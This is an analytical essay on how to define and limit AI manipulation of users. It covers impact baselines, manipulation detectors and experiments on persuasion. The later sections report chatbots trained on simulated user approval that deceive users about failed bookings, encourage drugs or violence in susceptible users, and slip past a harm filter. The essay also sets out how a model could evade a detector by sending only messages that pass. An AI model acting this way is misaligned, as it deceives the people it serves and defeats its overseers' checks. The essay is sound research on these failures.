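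Suppose the system can recommend a gardening video or a conspiracy video, and the conspiracy video would give the user a taste for similar ones. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Gardening video | Conspiracy video |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click now | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Later clicks, with the tastes the user would really have | 5 | 9 |
| Later clicks, with the tastes the user would have by default | 5 | 5 |
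| Ordinary total | 5.6 | 9.5 |
| Path-specific total | 5.6 | 5.5 |

The ordinary system recommends the conspiracy video because the change in the user's taste leads to enough later clicks to make up for the one it may lose today. The path-specific objective doesn't count clicks gained through that change, so a system with this objective recommends the gardening video.

Unlike a system penalised for changes in what people value, this one doesn't try to preserve the user's tastes, and if they change for some other reason, it adapts to them. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way would give 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. An agent that treats the person's position as delicate evaluates every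 plan as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way.

In one version of the experiment, the agent acted at random a tenth of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person by mistake and then used the clear path. Its average reward was 1.43, against 1 for an agent that made no mistakes. When the researchers counted each push as a loss of 11, the average was 0.9. They consider the agent's ability to respond to changed circumstances desirable in many cases. Even so, the agent walks past someone in a river to get an ice cream, because its objective gives it no incentive to get the person into the river or to help them.

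To set the default, designers can simulate what would happen under a policy they trust, assume a rule for how tastes drift by themselves, or freeze tastes as they are now. They cannot in general measure a path-specific effect by experiment when it unfolds over several steps, because it depends on a situation that never occurs, in which the AI takes one action and the user's tastes respond to another. They can calculate the effect in a simulation, but the result is only as good as the simulation. They must also decide which parts of the world are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

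### Influence that nobody aimed at

In 2021, Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised an objection to designs of this kind. If two things are statistically connected, an AI that pursues one may systematically push the other, even though it has no incentive to. Suppose the conspiracy video in the table is also the more enticing of the two, with a 0.7 chance of a click now instead of 0.5. Its path-specific total rises to 5.7, above the 5.6 for gardening. The system recommends it to get today's click, and the user still develops a taste for conspiracy theories. Farquhar and colleagues give a similar example, in which the content that a user finds most interesting is also the content that would radicalise them.

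The connection can also spoil the calculation. To fill in the row for default tastes, the system has to estimate how often someone would click later if they had watched the conspiracy video but kept their old tastes. If everyone's tastes change after watching it, the records contain no such person. The system might then attribute the extra clicks to something else the video changed, such as which channels the viewer had heard of. That explanation fits the records equally well, but it implies that holding tastes fixed makes no difference to later clicks. The total for the conspiracy video then goes back up to 9.5, so the system behaves as though nobody had cut the route.

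Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method does not prevent side effects, but they argue that it is safe when the delicate part of the world is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable part to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They suggest that people's political beliefs might be stable, because most people can think critically and influences pull them in many directions. They add that nobody can prove stability, which is a matter of degree, and that researchers have to assess it case by case. They also point out that several earlier proposals relied on the same unstated assumption.

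Their own experiment includes a case where the assumption fails. They trained recommenders on a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which people become more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it. The training did not noticeably reduce the accuracy of the recommendations, and it did not affect loyalty, which the researchers had not treated as delicate. Even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more because it kept showing people the same topics.

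We don't know whether real opinions are stable enough. GPT-4o shifted people's views of feminism when nobody had given it a stance, which shows that influence can change opinions without anyone aiming it. That shift was small, which fits the puzzle box reasonably well. But the argument that people can resist these influences assumes that the influences come from many directions. If millions of people got their explanations of politics from the same few systems, a small unintended bias in one of them would meet less resistance than a newspaper's bias does now.

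### Explaining something difficult

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes considers an AI that gives people relevant information and has no opinion about what they end up wanting. He thinks the idea has many merits and fits ordinary intuitions about manipulation well. He rejects it because he doubts that a brain-like AI could explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understood it. He hopes advanced AI will discover true and important things, especially about how to make AI safe, and explain them to people, which he considers its most important use.

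He would like the AI to resemble a disagreeable nerd who notices where people are confused and keeps looking for a clearer way to put things. Such an AI would nominally be planning to influence only what people believe, but because beliefs and desires are entangled, it would also be planning, in part, to influence what they want. He expects that an AI that did not care what people believed after the conversation would give careless or incomprehensible answers.

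The counterfactual oracle illustrates his point. During an erasure event nobody hears the answer, so no scorer can reward the oracle for being clear. It can tell a patient what share of people survive five years after the operation, but it has no reason to phrase the figure so that she understands it. One could instead ask it to predict the explanation that a good doctor would write if nobody saw the oracle's answer. The doctor would care about the patient, and the prediction would reflect some of that care. But the oracle would then explain only what doctors can already explain, whereas Byrnes is thinking of discoveries that no human teacher yet understands.

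A commenter on the essay proposed a compromise in which the AI would aim for people to fully understand the evidence and arguments it had found, but not to reach any particular conclusion. In the surgery example, suppose the designers reward the adviser when the patient can correctly say how many of 100 people are alive one year and five years after each treatment. In the diagram, arrows run from the explanation to her understanding, and from her understanding to both the reward and her decision. No arrow leads from her decision to the reward, so the adviser has no incentive to control what she chooses. It could still try several ways of presenting the figures until she understood them, which is the persistence Byrnes wants. The insurer's AI would not fit this compromise, because it quotes the death rate to put her off the operation.

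The compromise answers much of the objection, but it brings back the incentive Armstrong distrusted when he considered rewarding an AI for its listeners' understanding. An adviser that cares about her test results might drill her in the answers or frighten her into concentrating. The choice of test also matters. In the example of the two overestimated options, the person would have passed any test about the second option and still chosen badly, because nobody tested them on the first.

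People can also understand an argument and still reject its conclusion more easily in some subjects than in others. Someone who claims to follow every step of a mathematical proof but rejects the theorem has misunderstood something, and a teacher should keep explaining. But someone who understands every argument that a planned AI system is dangerous, and still wants to build it, may be biased or may weigh the risks differently. The commenter would have the AI stop at that point, even if the person was biased. If the AI is right about the danger, stopping could lead to serious harm.

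But the AI may be wrong. Another commenter said the disagreeable nerd is hard to tell apart from a sincere conspiracy theorist or religious believer, who also wants to clear up other people's confusion, and that the speaker may be unable to tell which one they are. A rule that makes the AI stop arguing once people understand its arguments makes it less persuasive when it is right, but leaves people free to notice when it is wrong.

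A third commenter would permit an AI to influence beliefs only in certain situations, and mostly with only near-term effects in mind. For example, an AI could help people think through a company's rules for its models without considering what rules they would write as a result. If it thought they were likely to write a bad rule, it should leave them a note explaining why rather than frame the discussion so that they chose differently. The commenter accepted Byrnes's warning that this would make some answers worse, and shared his worry that an AI with strong goals of its own could gradually weaken such guidelines.

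Byrnes's objection therefore succeeds against an AI that disregards every effect on its listener's mind. It is weaker against one that aims only at the listener's understanding, although the entanglement he describes remains. In his exchange with Byrnes, Harms said that an AI should be free to tell him a shop is closed, but should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. An AI rewarded for how well he understood pig farming would get no extra reward if he gave up bacon, but it might still tell him those stories because they are part of understanding the subject.

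## Whether "no influence" itself avoids human values

A designer who only removes an AI's aim of influencing people still has to choose a default action and decide which parts of a person's mind are delicate. A designer who limits the AI's effects has to choose a baseline and what to measure. Armstrong suspects that such choices bring human values back in. In the essay where he doubted that anyone could define manipulation without those values, he also said he thought it impossible, in full generality, to build a low-impact AI without assuming anything about what people care about. He expected the problem to become easier if the AI's values were close to people's or if it had fewer physical means of acting.

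### Three baselines for one patient

The patient deciding about surgery chooses it with probability 0.40 if her adviser says nothing and 0.70 if the adviser tells her the true success rate. Suppose she would choose surgery with probability 0.60 after talking to an ordinary physician and 0.70 with full information. The table gives the size of each message's effect under each baseline.

| What the adviser says | Against silence (0.40) | Against an ordinary physician (0.60) | Against full information (0.70) |
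|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| The true success rate | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| The same rate, put as a death rate | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| A false success rate | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |

Measured against silence, telling her the true success rate has an effect of 0.30 and saying nothing has none. Measured against full information, the order reverses. A strict rule of "no influence" would therefore forbid the adviser to tell her the rate under the first baseline and forbid it to keep quiet under the second. If the baseline is instead the share of such patients whom physicians lead to choose surgery, the option with less influence changes at 0.55, halfway between 0.40 and 0.70. Silence has less influence if that share is 54%, but telling her the rate has less if it is 56%.

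No choice of baseline separates the lie from the truth, and the lie satisfies the equality exactly when the baseline is full information. The problem is the quantity measured. A designer could instead measure whether patients have a roughly correct idea of the success rate. Suppose 30% do when the adviser is silent, 90% after hearing the true rate and 5% after hearing the false one. This quantity separates the two messages, but with silence as the baseline, a no-effect condition penalises the truth (0.60) more than the lie (0.25), because it counts improvements and losses alike. To penalise the lie more, the designer has to prefer accurate beliefs to inaccurate ones, which is a value, though one few people would object to.

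### Which baselines are matters of fact

Silence is the easiest baseline to specify. Researchers can hide the adviser's answer from a random half of patients and count how many choose surgery, without judging whether surgery is good for them. But there is more than one kind of silence. A patient who asks a question and gets no answer may take the silence as bad news, which can't happen to a patient who never had an adviser. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, in which nobody ever turned the AI on, has a similar problem. If the signal that starts the AI failed to arrive, its owners would probably try again, so the designer has to stop the AI from taking those later attempts into account.

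Researchers can also measure what happens after an ordinary consultation, but they have to decide which physicians' consultations count as ordinary. Physicians who earn a fee for each operation may recommend more operations. The average over every physician in a country is an empirical fact, but using it as the baseline treats those physicians' influence as acceptable, regardless of what caused it.

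Full information is different because nobody can tell a patient everything, so somebody has to decide which facts are relevant to her and how to present them. The figure of 0.70 assumes that she is given full information as a success rate. The death rate contains the same information but leads to a probability of 0.30. If 0.30 were the baseline, the true success rate would have an effect of 0.40 and the death rate would have none. Specifying the full-information baseline therefore requires a view about which presentation leaves her best informed.

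A designer can describe silence or an average physician without judging what is good, but cannot determine by measurement which of them to use. People may prefer silence to protect the patient from pressure, or the physician to protect her from neglect, and either preference depends on what they think an adviser owes her.

### What a person would conclude with unlimited time

A more ambitious baseline is what a person would conclude after reflecting for as long as they liked in good conditions. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* considers this version, in which an AI's influence counts as counsel if it pushes people towards those conclusions and as manipulation if it pushes them away.

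Unlike silence, this baseline would let an AI teach. Matching it exactly would even require the AI to influence people, since hardly anyone has finished reflecting. It also ignores how the AI influences them. If the patient would choose surgery on reflection, an adviser's lie that gets her to choose it would count as counsel.

Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering but has several doubts, which he says he has not thought through. A person with infinite time might go mad, so the designer would need some other stopping point. Some people might never arrive at true beliefs, and others might be unhappy with where they would end up. An AI that served those imagined conclusions might also refuse correction from the actual person. He wonders whether the baseline defines manipulation or just gives the AI a different goal, closer to learning people's values. He also has no idea how to train a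 brain-like AI to want something so abstract.

People may also disagree about what counts as "good conditions". A believer might think people reflect best within a religious community, while an atheist might think they reflect best outside one. The two could agree about every psychological fact and still choose different baselines.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay described, with low confidence, a proposal from the Alignment Research Center that consults many possible future selves instead of one ideal self. The AI imagines the person's long-term future self after each action it could take, and takes an action only if those selves, taken together, like it. Suppose a persuasive advertisement would make someone want a world full of paperclips. Most of the person's possible future selves never see the advertisement and would hate that world, so the AI does not show it.

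The commenter also worked through a harder case, in which an AI can give someone experiences that change how much they care about cats compared with dogs. The first experience shifts their view by 1/2 a point, the next by 1/4, and so on, and each can push either way. By choosing the experiences, the AI could move the person almost a full point in either direction. But if all sequences count equally, the shifts average to zero. If instead the only available experience moves people one full point towards cats, and having it counts the same as never having it, the average moves by 0.5. Perhaps having the experience should count for less if it would be very strange and complicated to arrange, or for more if avoiding it would be complicated.

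The proposal therefore needs a starting probability for each action and a rule for combining the future selves. The commenter would allow people to ignore selves with crazy beliefs, but someone has to decide which beliefs are crazy. Another commenter, who also favoured combining many possible futures, said explicitly that a person's values determine which futures should count.

### Which utility functions count

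A designer could measure an AI's effect on many goals at once instead of choosing one standard. Attainable utility preservation does this with its auxiliary goals, and the result depends on which goals are in the set. Armstrong and Levinstein would like the set in their own version to represent more or less everything humans may really care about. They suggest that an AI could pick a class of utility functions likely to contain people's actual or potential ones, and they would add others in case they had missed something.

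Armstrong's argument against a value-free set of utility functions starts with an AI that does something useful and that people would agree has little impact. One can always write a utility function that depends only on that useful act and ranks it as the worst thing the AI could have done, which makes the measured impact enormous. The designer has to exclude that function as unreasonable. Armstrong argued that nobody can say which functions are reasonable without drawing partly on human values, though he admitted that he was relying more on experience than on a complete formal argument.

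The function in his argument is contrived, but people could have held stranger values than they do. Another participant in the debate over impact measures imagined a society that prized human superiority at games above almost everything else. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, would have been a catastrophe for that society.

A reader who defended attainable utility preservation replied that Armstrong's argument proves too much. For any friendly AI, some utility function ranks its behaviour as the worst possible, but nobody concludes that an AI cannot be friendly to people. The reader added that designers choose the set of utility functions, so they can leave out any invented to defeat the method. A very broad range of simple functions would be enough, such as ones that reward staying switched on or seeing as many blue pixels as possible. An AI that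 seized power would change how well it could do on nearly all of them.

Armstrong agreed that an AI can be friendly to people without being friendly to every conceivable goal, but he replied that the meaning of "friendly" depends on people's values. On this point, his reply is the stronger one. The comparison with friendliness shows that his argument does not rule out low impact, but it cannot show that low impact is free of values, because friendliness itself depends on them.

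The claim about simple functions is more promising, but whether it holds depends on how the designer combines them. Armstrong is right if the set contains every function that scores a possible world from 0 to 1, and the penalty is the largest change in any expected score. One of these functions gives 1 to worlds in which the adviser stays silent and 0 to all others, so every message receives the maximum penalty of 1, whether it is a success rate or a threat.

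Suppose the penalty is the average change in the adviser's prospects over 100 simple goals. If telling the patient the true success rate changes those prospects by 0.5 on two goals, the penalty is 0.01. If disabling its off-switch changes them by 0.5 on ninety goals, the penalty is 0.45. The penalty therefore distinguishes disabling the off-switch from giving an ordinary answer, without any information about what people value. Turner and colleagues also found that their method tended to preserve an agent's ability to pursue the correct goal even when the set didn't include that goal, so a designer could make some mistakes in choosing the set without causing a disaster. However, telling the patient a false success rate may change the adviser's prospects on the same two goals by the same amounts, in which case the penalty would also be 0.01 and would not distinguish the lie from the truth.

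Armstrong made a similar point with the example of a robot that can kick a bucket of water into a pool. The water may be ordinary, or it may have sentimental value that is lost for good once the water mixes with the pool. A defender of attainable utility preservation answered that the robot would walk round the bucket, and that the method aims to stop an AI from taking power away from people, not to judge every bucket. Armstrong replied that a robot will sometimes need to kick the bucket, and that an AI will never act if it refuses to do anything that is irreparable according to some utility function. Another participant pointed out that a measure with no information about human preferences can give the same penalty for kicking either bucket.

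By September 2021 Alex Turner, who had developed the method with colleagues, was less excited about the idea of an AI that does something useful without changing the world much. He told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, that his reason was that he expected bad competitive dynamics even if such an AI were built, not that the method needed human values.

### How much a designer needs to know

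The remaining disagreement is about how much information about human values is necessary. In *General alignment plus human values or alignment via human*, Armstrong argues that an AI must have some impact, and that human values define which impacts are "large" or "dangerous". The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed but called this a very weak conclusion. He said that any realistic safe AI will contain some information about human values, and that the language model GPT-3 already contained a great deal. He saw no reason for designers to have to build in all human values.

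Shah would have the AI behave like a well-motivated personal assistant, who explains the options and their consequences and then asks what the person wants. If the answer depends on the order of the questions, the assistant should ask how the person would like to be asked. If that does not help, it can choose at random or take an average. An adviser that tossed a coin to decide whether to quote the success rate or the death rate would leave the patient with a 0.50 chance of choosing surgery. That probability matches none of the three baselines, but nobody has chosen which way to push her.

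Shah's answer suggests that a complete theory of values is unnecessary, but the condition still depends on values. An AI that knows what people value does not automatically apply that knowledge when it measures its influence, so the designer still has to tell it which knowledge to use.

Another participant thought it mattered little whether an impact measure was free of human values, as long as it was easier to design than an AI that learns everything people want. With one method, an AI learns something like an impact measure just by examining the state in which it finds the world. An unbroken vase in a busy room, for example, suggests that people have been taking care not to break it. Such evidence is less helpful with persuasion, because an AI can infer little from the state of a room about how its occupants want to be persuaded.

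### Exact equality and tolerance

A designer has to compare the importance of different effects only if the condition allows small changes. If every quantity on the list must be exactly what it would have been under the baseline, the weight given to each one makes no difference, because a change of zero multiplied by any weight is still zero. The designer therefore doesn't have to decide how much the patient's operation matters compared with the air pressure in Dhaka.

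A tolerance above zero requires weights again. Suppose one message changes the patient's chance of choosing surgery by 0.10 and her chance of asking her sister to move in by 0.40. Another changes her chance of choosing surgery by 0.30 and nothing else. With equal weights, the totals are 0.50 and 0.30, so a limit of 0.40 permits only the second message. If surgery counts five times as much, the totals are 0.90 and 1.50, and a limit of 1.00 permits only the first. Adding up the changes without weights still treats them all as equally important. If the probabilities must stay exactly equal, both messages fail whatever the weights.

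Exact equality still depends on what the designer chooses to list and how finely the designer divides it. Armstrong and Levinstein note that continuous quantities need "a sensible binning", or division into ranges. If the list records only whether a patient survives for five years, advice that shortens her survival from fifteen years to six doesn't change the record.

Armstrong and Levinstein also consider doing without a list and comparing the overall shapes of the two probability distributions, such as their averages, spreads and peaks. They reason that a powerful AI would concentrate the possible futures around its own goal. This method still requires a way to measure the distance between possible worlds, and they warn that an AI might thoroughly rearrange the world and still produce a distribution with a similar shape. The same thing happens on a small scale if an adviser raises the patient's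 chance of choosing surgery from 0.40 to 0.60. The variance, a standard measure of spread, is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 both before and after, although at least 20 patients in every 100 have changed their decision.

Requiring exact equality over a long list permits little except the baseline itself. Armstrong and Levinstein, who measured impact by detectability, first required a difference of exactly zero, then settled on the ten-to-one threshold, which they call somewhat arbitrary. A short list is more practical. For example, a designer could require that an adviser have no predictable effect on a patient's vote, and the adviser could still discuss surgery with her at length. But the designer would have decided that votes need protection and medical choices do not.

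A perfect score also does not guarantee that people would accept what the AI did. One reader of Armstrong's essay pointed out that many people would object to an AI that only watched them, because they would not want it to record their sex lives. If they never found out, the recording might not change anything they believed, wanted or did.

### What would settle the dispute

The example of the two buckets refutes the strongest claim, that a condition could give the right result in every case with no information about values. If everything the robot can measure is the same in both cases, it has to treat them alike, but people want it to treat them differently. Researchers could investigate by experiment how much information about values a useful condition needs.

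Researchers could recruit groups of people who disagree about medicine, religion and politics, and ask each group which of several hundred AI messages influence a listener unacceptably. Before seeing the answers, they would fix one baseline, one list of quantities, and one set of weights and limits. They would then compare the resulting verdicts with each group's answers, and repeat the comparison after adding facts about that group's values, a few at a time.

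If the fixed condition agreed with every group about as well as the group's members agreed with one another, designers could largely do without information about values. If a few broad facts were enough to reach that level of agreement, Shah would be right that the necessary knowledge is modest. But if agreement kept improving until the researchers had modelled nearly everything a group cared about, "no influence" would need the same theory of human values as "no undue influence", and designers would gain little by using it instead.

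## Whether an approximate definition holds up under optimisation

A rule against manipulation could match people's judgements on several hundred messages and still fail on the next one, if an AI had picked that message because the rule allowed it. Optimisation means searching many options for the one that scores best, while an AI is running or while its developers train it. Whether people think a rough definition is enough or want an exact one tends to depend on whether they assume that the AI will search for gaps in it.

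Searching for the most persuasive message can greatly increase an adviser's influence, even within strict limits. Suppose an adviser may tell a patient any five of twenty approved, true facts about an operation, in any order. That gives it 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 = 1,860,480 possible messages. Suppose also that the messages' effects on her probability of choosing surgery follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of two percentage points. A message picked at random would then usually change that probability by less than four points. If the effects were independent, the strongest message would change it by about ten. The real maximum would be lower because many messages share the same facts, but it would still be much larger than the effect of a typical random message.

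### Reasons to accept a rough rule

As a partial remedy, Armstrong suggests banning some extreme practices. He expects a ban to work best on an AI of limited ability, which would have to fall back on methods less likely to be manipulative. Designers could also bring the AI's values closer to people's, because an AI whose goals nearly match its users' has less need to manipulate them and can use milder methods when it does. Armstrong thinks these two remedies, perhaps with some physical constraints, might produce an AI that is very unlikely to manipulate people much.

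A commenter on *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* was more hopeful. They agreed that the problem has no solution in the limit, but thought it might be fairly easy to solve well enough. In that case, people would get a future they liked a great deal, by both their present standards and their eventual ones, even if it was not the one they most wanted by any particular criterion.

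Another reader suggested that if the parts of an AI's mind learned to overwrite one another's goals with strange strings of text, their defences might keep up with the attacks. A part that discovered such a string would probably first make itself immune to it. Once all the parts had done this, an attempt to change another part's goals would look more like ordinary argument, with evidence and competing explanations, as long as the parts could also spot lies. But people cannot rewrite their own minds to become immune. A third reader imagined that the ability to protect one's goals might grow faster with intelligence than the ability to overwrite someone else's. Highly intelligent agents would then be safe from one another, but less intelligent agents, including people dealing with a more intelligent AI, would still be vulnerable.

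### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

The simplest rough rule is a list of forbidden techniques. Davidson (2023), in *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, proposes using AI to enforce such a list. In one of his examples, a misaligned chatbot tries to turn people against those who work on AI safety. A second, narrower AI would check the chatbot's output for known manipulation techniques. Before release, developers would train the chatbot not to use them. If it used them later, the developers would record this as evidence of misalignment and train it to stop.

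A detector for a list of manipulation techniques takes little effort to build and doesn't require a general definition of manipulation. But an AI can still use any technique missing from the list. Byrnes compares his worry about AI to the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem, in which a system that cannot use its preferred method switches to the most similar one that isn't blocked.

A detector also makes mistakes about the techniques it covers. Suppose it catches 99 out of 100 manipulative messages. A chatbot that ignored the detector and sent 100 such messages would get about one through and set off 99 alarms. A chatbot that could predict the detector's verdicts might draft 500 messages and send only those that would pass. If the detector's mistakes are independent, about five would pass, and the chance that at least one would is 99.3%. The developers would see no alarms, because the chatbot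 never sent the rest.

*The limits of corrigibility* argues more generally that no list of unacceptable behaviours could be complete if an AI could convince anyone of anything in a gentle and enjoyable hour of conversation. Designers would have to judge the AI by its results, comparing what a person had come to do, believe or value with some ideal outcome, which would require establishing people's true values. The essay suggests that designers have a better chance of making an AI's answers accurate and informative, perhaps by training on examples or using formal methods.

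One of Armstrong's readers preferred a list of permitted techniques, which forbids anything not on it, including techniques nobody has thought of yet. An adviser permitted only to state approved facts, define terms and answer direct questions cannot use a new kind of emotional appeal.

An AI can still influence someone by how it combines the items on a permitted list. In the example of the twenty facts, every fact is harmless, and the influence comes from which five the adviser picks and in what order. The designers could fix the selection and the order too, but then the adviser, like a leaflet, could not respond when the patient misunderstood something. With the low-bandwidth oracle, designers accept this limitation and list whole answers instead of types of statement.

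Somebody also has to decide which facts belong on the permitted list. Wei Dai asked whether a proposal like Davidson's would work on philosophical topics, where people have no list of statements they can be very sure are true or false. The same question applies to the permitted list. Deciding which facts to approve is fairly straightforward when the topic is survival after surgery, but much harder when it is whether to have children.

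The commenter who would let an AI influence beliefs only in certain situations also suggested changing the permissions over time. Early on, an AI could help companies understand the risks of AI. Later, when people were reflecting on their ultimate values, it might offer guidance only on certain descriptive claims, without planning for what they would conclude. The commenter would sometimes let an AI act on the further consequences of changing people's beliefs, provided it did so openly and "without much optimization pressure". This last condition limits how hard the AI searches rather than what it may say. In the example of the twenty facts, an adviser that compared only ten messages would expect the strongest to move the patient by about three points instead of ten. However, it is hard to check how many options an AI considered.

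### An AI that reports its own doubtful cases

The proposal that an obedient AI should report borderline cases to its user does not need a list. The reader who proposed it, in the exchange about pink ponies, thought it safer than training an AI to share people's values. An AI with many values has to weigh its reluctance to manipulate against its other goals, so one that also values ponies might accept a little manipulation to get a lot of them. An AI whose overriding goal is to follow instructions would put the instruction not to manipulate ahead of the ponies, and the reader thought it could evade its own detector only by deceiving itself.

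The reader on the other side did not think self-deception was necessary, because the AI only has to search for a plan that gets the person to respond as it wants without setting off the detector. This reader also worried that the standards for honesty would leave room for strategy. If the AI honestly disclosed a plan to promote ponies, the reader would switch it off, but that would be "cold comfort" if somebody else with a similar AI left theirs on a few days later.

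A different commenter described how this could happen without the AI intending to evade the rule. An AI might measure only roughly how manipulative a plan is, but measure precisely how well the plan achieves its goals. If it rounds manipulation to the nearest whole point, for example, a plan with 0.4 points of manipulation counts as having none. The AI would then choose that plan over an honest one for even a tiny gain, and would do the same in every later decision. Byrnes replied that the part of the AI that cares about norms might notice a pattern gradually shifting people's judgement, and object to it. He added that it might not, and that he was stuck on how to find out.

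Someone could also try to improve the definition as people learn more. One commenter suggested training a fast, capable AI to predict the conclusions of a slower process for revising beliefs, one that people already trust. The AI would learn from how people's opinions change over time, so nobody would need to supply correct answers. It would have a reason not to manipulate people, since opinions it had distorted would no longer be trustworthy feedback. Byrnes thought this goal was too complex and abstract to give the brain-like AI he studies, and took no position on whether it would suit language models.

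### Training on the approval of simulated users

Language models can learn to exploit gaps without anyone telling them to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, they gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained it on the results. They used about 128,000 different conversation openings across four settings.

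| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a wish to take drugs, steal or be violent | To encourage the user |
| Booking a ticket | Not admitting that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | The user's good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

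The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues did not need a full definition of manipulation. They called a user "gameable" if harmful methods could win that user's approval. The simulation recorded users' approval and whether they took the risky action, while OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged most of the chatbot's behaviour. It mostly judged cases that few people would dispute, such as encouraging someone to use drugs.

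In the therapy setting, the researchers also made only some of the users gameable. Another language model wrote the users' backgrounds, making gameable users seem gullible or over-dependent on their therapist and the others independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to identify and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the backgrounds did not describe anyone as gullible.

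A developer who looked only at average ratings could easily miss this. Suppose good advice gets a thumbs-up from 60% of both gameable and other users, while encouragement gets one from 90% of gameable users and 10% of the others. If the chatbot encouraged everybody, its approval would fall to 11.6%. If it encouraged only the gameable 2%, approval would rise from 60% to 60.6%. Training pushes towards this second behaviour because it gets the highest score available, even though the gain is tiny.

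The result suggests a weakness in Armstrong's second remedy. A chatbot trained to please its users has a goal that matches their interests in most conversations, and the manipulation appears in the few where the goal and those interests differ. Bringing an AI's values closer to people's on average may therefore do little to protect the people it has most to gain from manipulating.

The experiment has several limits as a forecast. The users were simulated, the conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and Williams and colleagues call the setting with risky actions unrealistic. When they tried longer conversations, training became unstable and produced no significant further increase in harm. The models are also old and small, although the same behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. The experiment does establish that a fairly crude training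 method can find the gaps in a rough measure of user satisfaction.

### What safety data and filters changed

Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the harm in two ways. First, they mixed examples from two public safety datasets into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up to 75% of the data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem. Training on user approval often had no effect on scores for toxicity or for sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. When only 2% of users were gameable, the scores were no different from the original model's.

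The second method was closer to Davidson's detector. GPT-4o-mini examined each conversation before training and rejected the harmful ones. The researchers tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, a five-point scale, and a version that trained the chatbot to avoid whatever the filter rejected. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking setting, the filter could stop the chatbot from learning to claim that a failed booking had succeeded. Instead, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This fits the nearest unblocked strategy problem. A detector can recognise a false statement fairly easily, but a question about the weather is harmful only because of why the chatbot asks it. The filter also made the harm harder for users to notice,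 since people eventually discover that they have no ticket but may never discover why they decided not to travel.

The filter failed differently in the therapy and political settings, where it removed much of the clearly harmful material but the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. A rough definition can therefore fail even if the detector handles the obvious cases well, because training can extend a pattern found in the borderline ones. GPT-4o-mini also both filtered the conversations and scored the results, so the scoring may have missed some of the same subtle behaviour as the filter.

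Williams and colleagues also examined the private reasoning a trained chatbot wrote before replying, which bears on the proposal that an AI should report its own doubtful cases. In that reasoning, the chatbot almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often it planned to deceive users for the users' own benefit. When the researchers confronted it about treating gameable users differently, it either refused to continue or defended what it had done.

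A chatbot like this would report few doubtful cases, because it described its worst advice as help. It resembles the people in Byrnes's essay who get good at influencing others and call it leadership. The evidence is not conclusive, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Also, no one had trained this chatbot to put its users' instructions first, as the pink-pony proposal requires. But a designer who relies on an AI to report its own doubtful cases needs to show that training has not also changed what the AI counts as manipulation.

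### How far an AI can move opinions

These simulations do not show how strongly an AI can influence real people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included debating champions and professional canvassers, many of them competing for prizes of up to £1,000.

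| Persuader | Rise in agreement compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI (first two experiments combined) | 13.9 |

In the first two experiments, none of the human persuaders had a higher estimated effect than the AI. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

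Most of the effect on opinions later disappeared. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, and 2,782 rated the proposals again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

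*The limits of corrigibility* assumes an AI that can convince anyone of anything in an hour, and these AIs are a long way from that. About half of the people who began as opponents did not change sides, and a single conversation had only a small effect after most of a year. But the experiments did not test what happens when people talk to the same AI every day.

### What the size of the effect leaves open

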